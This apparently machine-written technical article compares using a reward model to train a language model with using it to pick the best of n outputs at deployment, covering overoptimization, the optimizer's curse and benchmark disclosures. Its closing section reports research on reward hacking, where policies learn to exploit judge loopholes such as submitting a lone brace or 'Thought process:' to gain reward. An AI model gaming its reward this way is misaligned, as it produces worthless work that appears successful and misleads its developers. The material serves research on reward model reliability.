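# Using a training reward model to choose among outputs at deployment

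## Reward models and their two uses

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how good the response is. AI developers usually build one to train a language model. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its later responses score higher. Developers can also use the reward model after training. A deployed system can produce several responses to one request and return the one with the best score, or it can use scores on half-finished responses to decide how to continue. Researchers classify these methods as test-time or inference-time compute because they use extra computation when the system answers rather than during training.

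Both uses act on a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions, often with some randomness. A language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a sequence of tokens forms a response, so its policy is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). The same prompt can produce a different response each time, and selecting among outputs requires this variation.

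### Learning a score from comparisons

Many reward models learn from comparisons rather than from marks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which summary was better. They gathered about 64,000 such judgments. Their reward model began as a language model that could already summarize, to which they added a final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). They then trained it to minimize

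loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, after two statisticians who in 1952 proposed a model of paired contests in which the chance that one side wins depends only on the gap between the two sides' scores.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer A. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes A's score down and B's up. With a gap of 3, the predicted chance would be 95%, and the loss would be 0.05 if the labeler chose A and 3.05 if the labeler chose B.

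Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have produced the same predictions. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so training doesn't determine the zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it after training by shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

On news articles, which it had never seen in training, the larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). It was also biased towards longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

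### Using the score to change the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for those that scored worse. It does this by adjusting the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, over many rounds. When training ends, the developer can stop using the reward model, since the policy answers without it. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy this way using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm of this kind. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

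The policy did not chase the raw score alone. The full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_new(y|x) / π_original(y|x) ]

and the second term is a charge for moving away from the original policy. If training has made some response 20 times as probable as it used to be, the logarithm is about 3, and with β set at, say, 0.05 the response loses 0.15 from its score. Averaged over the responses that the new policy produces, that logarithm is the KL divergence between the two policies. It measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The unit is the nat (the logarithm is the natural one), and two identical policies are 0 nats apart. OpenAI, in a 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law, treats KL divergence as the amount of optimization a method has applied and gives a case that makes the unit easier to picture. Take a policy and keep sampling until a response falls in some chosen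 subset. The KL divergence of this procedure is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. Insisting on the top 1% of a policy's responses therefore costs 4.6 nats, and insisting on the top one in a thousand costs 6.9.

The penalty predates the summarization work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which labelers picked the best of four responses rather than of two, already used it to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The second effect matters because a reward model trained on comparisons between ordinary summaries can only extrapolate when it scores more unusual ones.

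### Using the score to choose

Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm: draw n independent responses from the policy, score each with the reward model, and return the one with the highest score. Setting n = 1 is the same as sampling from the policy directly. With n = 64, the user sees only one of the 64 responses.

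Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their larger policy by reinforcement learning, but they only had to do this once. Best-of-n needs no training beyond that of the reward model, but it multiplies the compute needed for every answer by roughly n. It can also only choose among responses that the policy produces, so ranking them is of little help if all n are bad. OpenAI describes best-of-n as competitive with reinforcement learning, and in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web, the best of 64 responses beat the policy trained by reinforcement learning.

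### When the score and the quality part ways

In both uses, the reward model's score stands in for a quality it is supposed to track, such as helpfulness, correctness, or safety. Khalaf and colleagues call the score the proxy reward and the quality the true or gold reward. Developers use a proxy because they usually can't compute the true reward.

Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced it by training a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Policies that had moved slightly from the original were better than it, but those that had moved further were worse, even though the reward model's scores predicted further improvement. For the policies that had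 moved furthest, the scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

This failure differs from overfitting, which RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes as a model memorizing its training examples. A reward model can do well on comparisons it has never seen, and optimizing a policy against it can still make the policy worse. This is because the new comparisons use the same kind of summaries as the training comparisons, while optimization moves the policy toward a different kind.

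### Learned scores and exact checkers

Some graders are ordinary programs rather than learned models. They can run code against unit tests (small checks that each part of a program behaves as it should), compare the last line of a mathematical solution with a reference answer, or check a formal proof line by line. People in the field use "verifier" for any grader of correctness, learned or not, which causes some confusion.

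Exact checkers apply a fixed rule, so persuasive wording does not change the result. The rule may still be narrower than what the developer wants. For example, a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a check of the final answer will pass it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which graded solutions to competition mathematics problems this way, lists such false positives as a known defect of the labels.

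A more basic difficulty is that a developer who trains with an exact checker may not have one for choosing among outputs at deployment. Somebody wrote reference answers for the training problems, but a user's question has none because the user doesn't know the answer. Code is a partial exception, since software projects often have their own tests. For other tasks, a learned model has to score the outputs.

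### How selection by reward model began

In their 2020 summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues used selection mainly to test whether their reward model was a better target than ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference. Best-of-n let them optimize either one to any chosen degree without a training run. Summaries chosen for high ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of human preference, than summaries chosen by the reward models.

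A year later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built a system around reranking in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They fine-tuned a "generator" on the training problems for only two passes through the data, because with more passes its solutions became too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They trained a separate verifier on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. Given a new problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest.

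Using a verifier improved on plain fine-tuning by about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would have. However, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning closely, because small verifiers were surprisingly useful and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem up to about 400, then began to drop. They attributed the drop to the wider search finding more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

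Cobbe and colleagues built and used that verifier only to select among outputs, not to train the generator. Their result is therefore evidence about scorers built for selection, and only indirectly about training reward models reused to choose outputs at deployment.

Lightman and colleagues write that a reward model can supply the signal for reinforcement learning or guide a search over samples, and that either way "the resulting system is only as reliable as the reward model itself". They judged their reward models entirely by best-of-n, counting how often the top-scoring solution was correct, and did not study reinforcement learning of the generator. This is a sensible way to compare reward models for selection, but assuming that they would rank the same way as training signals is a further step.

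### What laboratories disclose

Leading laboratories now report results that depend on selection, and some sell access to systems that run several attempts at once. An early example came with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. According to the teaching text *Reasoning & test-time compute*, o1 scored 74% on a 2024 mathematics competition with one sample per problem and 93% when the system reranked 1,000 samples.

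Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, when a learned scoring model chose among the equivalent of 256 samples. Anthropic said the scorer was a separate model and that the deployed product did not offer the method. Three months later, *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) described a procedure for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The system makes several attempts in parallel, discards any patch that breaks the project's visible tests, and uses "an internal scoring model" to choose from the rest. Anthropic used the same procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

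OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, used a similar method on the same benchmark. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes using unit test outcomes to train a dedicated critic that chooses among five attempts. It reports that this was more effective than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts.

| System | Single attempt | After selection |
|---|---|---|
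| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| OpenHands with critic | 60.6% | 66.4% |

Gains of 4.8 to 7.5 points are substantial, but in Anthropic's three cases they came from both the scoring model and the tests, which removed some of the bad patches before the model scored the rest. *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, in the newsletter Interconnects, also objected that the higher Claude 4 scores came from a version that users could not access.

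OpenAI sells such a version. Its system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as the ordinary reasoning model in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, available in ChatGPT. The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Pro describes that model in the same terms. OpenAI treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro setting, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks. The newest version is GPT-6 Astra Pro, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as available to some paying customers, without explaining how it works. Parallel compute doesn't require a reward model. The description would also fit a majority vote over the answers, or a second copy of the model checking the first.

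Anthropic does not state in any of its three posts whether the scoring model that selected outputs had also supplied rewards during Claude's training. Its descriptions of the model as "internal" and "separate" are compatible with either. Reuse would be convenient, because a laboratory that has trained a policy against a reward model already has a scorer for the kind of output it wants to rank. The alternative is to collect data and train another, as the OpenHands developers did. The benchmark gains do not establish whether reuse is also sound, since a score good enough for training may not be good enough for selection.

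## What training and selection each need from a score

A reward model returns the same number r(x, y) in both uses, but training and selection do different things with it. Most reinforcement learning for language models follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the average score fastest. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two rules are

training: move the weights along the average of [ r(x, y) − b(x) ] × ∇ log π(y|x)

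selection: return whichever of y₁, …, yₙ has the largest r(x, yᵢ)

In the training rule, ∇ log π(y|x) is the change to the weights that makes response y more probable. The baseline b(x) is usually the policy's average score on prompt x, and subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes. The term in brackets, called the advantage of the response, multiplies the change, so an advantage of 2 changes the weights twice as much as an advantage of 1. In the selection rule, best-of-n uses the score only to compare the response with the other n − 1.

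### Order and gaps

Replacing every score r with h(r), where h is any strictly increasing function, preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n returns the same response. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. Selection is therefore ordinal, meaning that it depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt, while the policy gradient is cardinal because it depends on the gaps between them.

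Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model for ranking outputs at inference need only match the true reward up to an increasing transformation. They call this order consistency and argue that an ordinary classifier can supply such a score.

For training with a KL penalty this is not enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a standard result about the policy that best trades reward against the penalty:

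π_trained(y|x) ∝ π_original(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Wang and colleagues then consider two very good responses, which people prefer to some reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, respectively. The responses' Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3, so training with β = 1 multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10. If the developer first subtracts the reference answer's score from each score and applies the function log σ, the factor drops to 1.01. Wang and colleagues favor the transformed score because a person would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably. In their experiments, the transformed score produced better policies. When a difference is too small to matter, a developer can shrink the gap in scores to reduce its effect on training. Best-of-n would still return the second response,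 because it picks the highest-scoring response even if the lead is only 0.001.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a general way to compare uses of a reward by listing the transformations that leave each use's result unchanged. The trained policy in the formula above stays the same only if the transformation adds a constant to all scores for a prompt. Best-of-n selects the same output under any increasing transformation. By this standard, selection requires less of the score than training does. However, the comparison covers changes of scale and leaves out mistakes in the ranking.

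### Dividing four scores by 100

Suppose a policy can give four responses to a prompt, each with probability 25%, and the reward model scores them 3, 1, 0 and −2. For simplicity, the policy has one adjustable weight per response, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the weights. The gradient for each weight is the response's probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average score of 0.5. The table shows the result of one training step of size 1, first with the original scores and then with every score divided by 100.

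| Response | Score | Advantage | Probability after one step | Same, with scores divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 | 42.3% | 25.2% |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 25.6% | 25.0% |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| D | −2 | −2.5 | 12.1% | 24.8% |

Best-of-n returns A under both the original and the divided scores if A is in the sample. Dividing the scores by 100 makes the training signal 100 times weaker, so one step barely moves the policy. With a KL penalty, more steps help only up to a point. At β = 1, the formula above gives A a final probability of 84% under the original scores and 26% under the divided ones. If the developer also divides β by 100, the probability stays at 84%.

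Developers often correct for scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, does this within a group of responses to the same prompt. In the example, GRPO would give both sets of scores the same advantages: 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39.

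Even with normalized scores, training still depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If A's score rises from 3 to 30, the order of the four responses stays the same, but the average rises to 7.25 and B's normalized advantage falls from 0.28 to −0.47. Training then makes B less probable instead of more probable. To remove the dependence on gaps, a developer has to train on ranks. *InfAlign* (2024) does this by replacing each score with its quantile among the policy's responses to the same prompt.

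Normalization also amplifies noise when the reward model can barely distinguish the responses, because dividing by a small standard deviation scales tiny score differences up to about one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum noise level for GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores on a prompt.

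### Averages and single picks

Training averages over many prompts and responses. If the reward model overrates some responses and underrates others at random, the errors push the weights in unrelated directions and partly cancel. A systematic bias, such as the preference for long summaries that Stiennon and colleagues measured, doesn't cancel. When the reward model is used for selection, even random errors don't cancel, because each user receives only the top-scoring response, and its score is more likely than the others to be too high (the optimizer's curse).

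Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score on a response the policy almost never gives has almost no effect on the policy gradient, because the gradient weights each response by its probability. Their guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of training, so it covers only responses that start out very rare. Best-of-n offers less protection against such errors. If the policy gives a bad response with probability 1 in 1,000 and the reward model rates it above everything else, best-of-n selects it whenever it is sampled, which happens about 6% of the time with n = 64 and 63% of the time with n = 1,000.

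Some errors even help training. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave an excellent response a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and the rest −1. When the mediocre response started out much more probable than the excellent one, training on the true reward made the mediocre response even more probable and then stalled. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 led the policy directly to the excellent one. They do not discuss selection, but the same error would do harm there. Whenever a sample contained the mediocre response and no excellent one, best-of-n would treat the mediocre response as no better than the bad ones.

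The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs it orders correctly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy predicts results in selection (best-of-n) and training (PPO). They built ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter language model by flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and measured how much was lost by optimizing one of the others instead. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. They attributed the difference to best-of-n being more local and stable. The difference also fits the fact that accuracy and selection both depend only on order. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), good selection did not guarantee good training. Three reward models performed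 similarly in best-of-n, but PPO training against two of them soon degraded the policy.

Accuracy is still an imperfect guide to selection, because it averages over pairs from the whole range of quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that with n = 64, about half of the responses best-of-n returns come from the top 1% of scores for the prompt. In one of their synthetic tests, a scorer with a rank accuracy of 0.83 made results worse once n grew large enough. They found such declines rarely on real sets of responses, and only in code generation.

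### Different prompts and a missing answer key

During training, the reward model scores responses to prompts the developer chose. The developer can inspect the scores, drop prompts on which the reward model does badly, and stop the run early. At deployment, the prompts come from users, and a bad score affects an answer that a user is waiting for.

Wen and colleagues found that measuring a reward model's accuracy on the kind of prompt it will be used for matters more clearly for selection than for training. Under best-of-n, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on math prompts, while accuracy on code prompts had a correlation of only 0.24 with those results. Under PPO this pattern disappeared, and even accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of just 0.15 with math results. They suggest this is because different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO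 training. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to rerank answers to one particular kind of question.

Many exact training rewards raise a different problem because they need an input that may be missing at deployment. A learned reward model computes r(x, y) from the prompt x and the response y, so it can run on any prompt. These exact rewards compute r(x, y, z), where z is a reference answer or a set of tests that somebody wrote for that prompt. Suppose a user asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if two of them refuse to sit together, and 64 samples contain five different answers. The training checker can't choose among the five because nobody has stored an answer to this question.

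Some exact rewards can also be computed at deployment. A proof checker, for example, needs only the statement and the proof. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues rewarded a model for meeting constraints such as starting the response with a verb. A program can check such constraints for a user's prompt too, if it can identify which ones the prompt contains.

A developer who trained on r(x, y, z) has no reward model to reuse at deployment and needs a scorer that works without z, like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. Such a scorer approximates the training reward and makes mistakes that the training reward did not. An excellent training reward is therefore weak evidence that the score at deployment will be good.

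### An accurate reward model that trains slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied why getting the order right is not enough for training. They compare two properties of a reward model, for a given prompt x:

accuracy = the probability that r(x, y) − r(x, y′) has the same sign as r_true(x, y) − r_true(x, y′), for a random pair of responses y and y′

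reward variance = the average of [ r(x, y) − r̄(x) ]² over responses y from the policy, where r̄(x) is the policy's average score

Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to produce. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, and a reward model can have any combination of accuracy and reward variance.

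Their first theorem gives a minimum training time. To raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether the proxy reward or the true one, the policy gradient needs at least

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network itself. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Dividing all scores by 100 cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000, which raises the minimum about 22-fold. The true slowdown can be larger. For the simple policy in the example above, with one weight per response, their proof gives an exponent of −1/2, so the same division raises the minimum 100-fold. Low variance makes the gradient small, and they show that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly later. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.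 *MMR1* (2025) gives a bound in the other direction, showing that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient step is at least proportional to the reward variance.

The second theorem compares two reward models for the one-weight-per-response policy. The first ranks every pair correctly, but its scores all fall in a very narrow band. The second gives a score of 1 to a single good response and scores near zero to all the others, which it ranks in reverse order. Its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, which is practically zero. Yet training with it takes time roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good response, while training with the perfectly accurate model can take arbitrarily long. A third theorem shows that which reward model is better for training can depend on the policy, because the variance of the scores depends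 on the policy too.

To test this, Razin and colleagues treated a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and used it to relabel a preference dataset. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other sources. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which shrinks the gaps between the scores of responses to those prompts but keeps their ranking. They normalized each reward model with a single factor for all prompts, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of the six and with the true reward.

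| Score used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The shrunken true reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and in a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with variance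 was only 0.41.

The head start did not last with longer training. The true reward leveled off sooner when training on a learned reward model than when training directly on the true reward, and it could then fall. This is overoptimization, which Razin and colleagues call reward hacking. Developers often train for only a few epochs, and the second theorem describes that early phase.

Further experiments used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on policies of up to about 3 billion. The best reward model varied with the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate. On a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, it raised the proxy reward by 0.47 and the true reward by 0.11, while a more accurate reward model raised them by 0.32 and 0.18.

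Razin and colleagues say that multiplying all the scores by a constant does not solve the problem, because it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. It did not change the pattern in their preliminary experiments. GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which should in principle undo the artificial shrinking in the sixth reward model, but their GRPO runs used only the public reward models.

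### What this implies for selection

Razin and colleagues prove one result about selection, which is that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n with any policy. If the score and the true reward rank the samples in the same order, the response with the top score is also the best one. The shrunken true reward that trained so slowly would therefore always select the best sample, except when rounding caused ties.

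Conversely, a reward model can train a policy well but select outputs badly. This is an inference from their construction, and they did not test it. Suppose the inaccurate reward model from the second theorem is used for selection, and its one favored response has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With n = 64, about 94% of sets of 64 responses don't include the favored one. The reward model ranks the other responses in reverse, so in those cases best-of-n returns the worst of the 64. The same reward model can still train the policy well because training can make the favored response common over many rounds.

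Real reward models are less extreme, but a weaker form of the inference still applies. The first reward model in the table ordered about two thirds of pairs correctly, which was enough to improve the policy's average response. But the response it scores highest among 64 samples may not be good. How quickly or successfully a policy trains is therefore only weak evidence of whether its reward model is fit for selection.

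High accuracy short of 100% doesn't guarantee good selection either. Imagine a reward model that ranks responses perfectly, except that it places the worst 1% above all the rest. Its pairwise accuracy is about 98%. The misjudged responses make up 1% of what the policy produces at the start of training, but 47% of what users receive with best-of-64.

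## How hard best-of-n pushes on the score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, correctly states that best-of-n worsens a problem that training already has, and that a larger n may worsen it further by turning up more outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. A common, stronger worry is that best-of-n puts more pressure on the score than training did. Training raises scores on average, while best-of-n gives the user the highest-scoring output it finds, so the score's errors should do the most harm there. This stronger claim is wrong as a general rule, although selection can expose errors that a particular training run never sampled.

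### How far selection moves the policy

The usual yardstick for optimization pressure is the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n there is a formula. Give each response a quantile u, the share of the policy's responses that score below it. For one random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers has density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the responses that best-of-n returns. Among those responses log u averages −1/n, which gives

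KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, multiplying it by 10 adds only about 2.3 nats. OpenAI concluded that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization. On tasks such as summarization, its reinforcement learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall, and reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

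*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. With a large n, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, which nearly doubles that output's probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is usually true for long answers but not for one-word answers.

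The factor n·u^(n−1) is never larger than n, so best-of-64 can make a response at most 64 times as probable as it was, whatever its score. Training isn't bound by this limit, and search that scores partial answers can exceed it by selecting many times within one response.

KL divergence also depends on the direction of measurement. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence of the original policy from the best-of-n policy at n − 1 − log n. For n = 64, that is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.2 in the reverse direction. The figure is larger because best-of-n rarely returns the low-scoring responses that the original policy often gives. Neither number by itself measures how much harm a mistaken score can do.

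### The optimizer's curse

In decision analysis, analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that analysts should expect the chosen alternative to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

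Responses to a prompt do differ in quality, so take a slightly richer model:

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.34, so the winner of best-of-64 has an average score of 1.41 × 2.34, or 3.3. Its quality averages only about 1.7. The other half of the score is error, because quality and error vary equally and a high score is equally likely to owe its height to either.

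Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this model. With both averages at zero,

expected quality at a given score = score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

The fraction is the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from quality. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the winner's average overestimate as √(V(1 − λ)) × m, where V is the variance of the error, λ is the reliability and m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. In the example, V = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the overestimate at n = 64 is 0.71 × 2.34, or 1.7. If a better reward model halves the standard deviation of the error, λ rises to 0.8, the overestimate drops to 0.5 and the winner's quality rises to 2.1.

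In this model, drawing more samples always improves the winner's average quality, though by less than the scores indicate. The average is 1.2 at n = 16, 1.7 at n = 64 and 2.3 at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their formula, in which the true reward must keep rising with the proxy if the errors are independent and normal. A fall in the true reward must therefore come from some other flaw in the score.

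### One bad response in a thousand

Now suppose that, as with the rare flaw described earlier, one response in 1,000 is bad but gets a reward model score of +10, higher than any other response. Best-of-n returns such a response whenever one is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

For comparison, training that fully optimizes the score under a KL penalty produces a policy with probabilities proportional to π_original(y|x) × exp(score/β), as in the previous section. An ordinary response has an average weight of exp(1/β²), because its score has a variance of 2. The bad response has a weight of exp(10/β) and an original probability of 0.001. At β = 2, these weights are 1.28 and 148. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives about 1.28 for all ordinary responses combined and 0.148 for the bad response, so the trained policy gives the bad response 10% of the time.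 At β = 1, the weights are 2.7 and about 22,000, and the policy gives the bad response 89% of the time.

To see the effect on average quality, suppose the bad response has a quality of −5.

| Method | KL (nats) | Bad response returned | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 6% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −2.3 |
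| Fully trained, β = 2 | 0.6 | 10% | −0.1 |
| Fully trained, β = 1 | 5.9 | 89% | −4.3 |

As n grows, average quality now peaks at about 1.3, for n between 40 and 50, and then declines even though the average score keeps climbing. The normal errors could not produce this rise and fall.

The trained policy does worse at both distances. At 0.6 nats it gives the bad response about 26 times as often as best-of-4 does, and no value of β brings its average quality above about 0.2. Training depends on the size of the score, whereas best-of-n depends only on its rank. If the bad response scored +100, best-of-n would return it exactly as often as before, but the policy trained at β = 2 would return it almost every time.

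Because the training objective rewards a high score and penalizes KL divergence from the original policy, the fully trained policy has the highest average score of any policy at its divergence. Best-of-n can at most equal that score at the same divergence, so training can raise the average score more than best-of-n does without moving further from the original policy.

The example makes training look worse than best-of-n because the flaw's score is so extreme. If the flaw scored +5 instead, best-of-64 would still return it about 6% of the time, but the policy trained at β = 1 would produce it only 5% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a case with five possible outputs and all scores between 0 and 1. The top-scoring output is nearly worthless, and the base policy produces it 0.5% of the time. The base policy's average true reward is 0.31.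 Best-of-n raises this to a peak of 0.68 at about n = 8, then lowers it towards 0.10 as n approaches 4,096. The trained policy peaks at 0.67 and is still at 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi computed, β = 0.05. When the bad output outscores the runner-up only narrowly, training at a moderate β barely raises its probability relative to the runner-up's, but best-of-n with a large n picks it almost every time.

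Wahi also considers a reward model that gives its top score to the most common output, a worthless response with an initial probability of 50%. Both methods then do harm from the start. Staying close to the original policy doesn't help if the reward model overrates something the policy often produces.

### Why a training run may not reveal the flaw

The formula for the fully trained policy describes the result of running optimization to completion. Actual runs stop earlier and can only reinforce responses they sample. A developer may therefore get a good policy from a reward model while learning little about the reward model's rare mistakes.

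Suppose the developer trains gently enough to reach the policy for β = 4. The policy then gives the bad response about 1% of the time, and somebody who reads 50 outputs has a 57% chance of never seeing it. The mean score has risen and ordinary answers are better, so the run looks like a success.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often a policy has to sample a flaw before training picks it up. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems, with another language model judging each answer right or wrong. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 patterns of this kind, Lyu and colleagues computed an exposure before training:

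exposure = responses per training step × probability of the pattern × probability that the judge accepts it

Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the starting policy contained any of these 14 patterns, and training without intervention led to no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a preliminary round of fine-tuning to make them more common. Exploitation then appeared in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and in all 12 the pattern exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 accepted responses per step was exploited in these runs.

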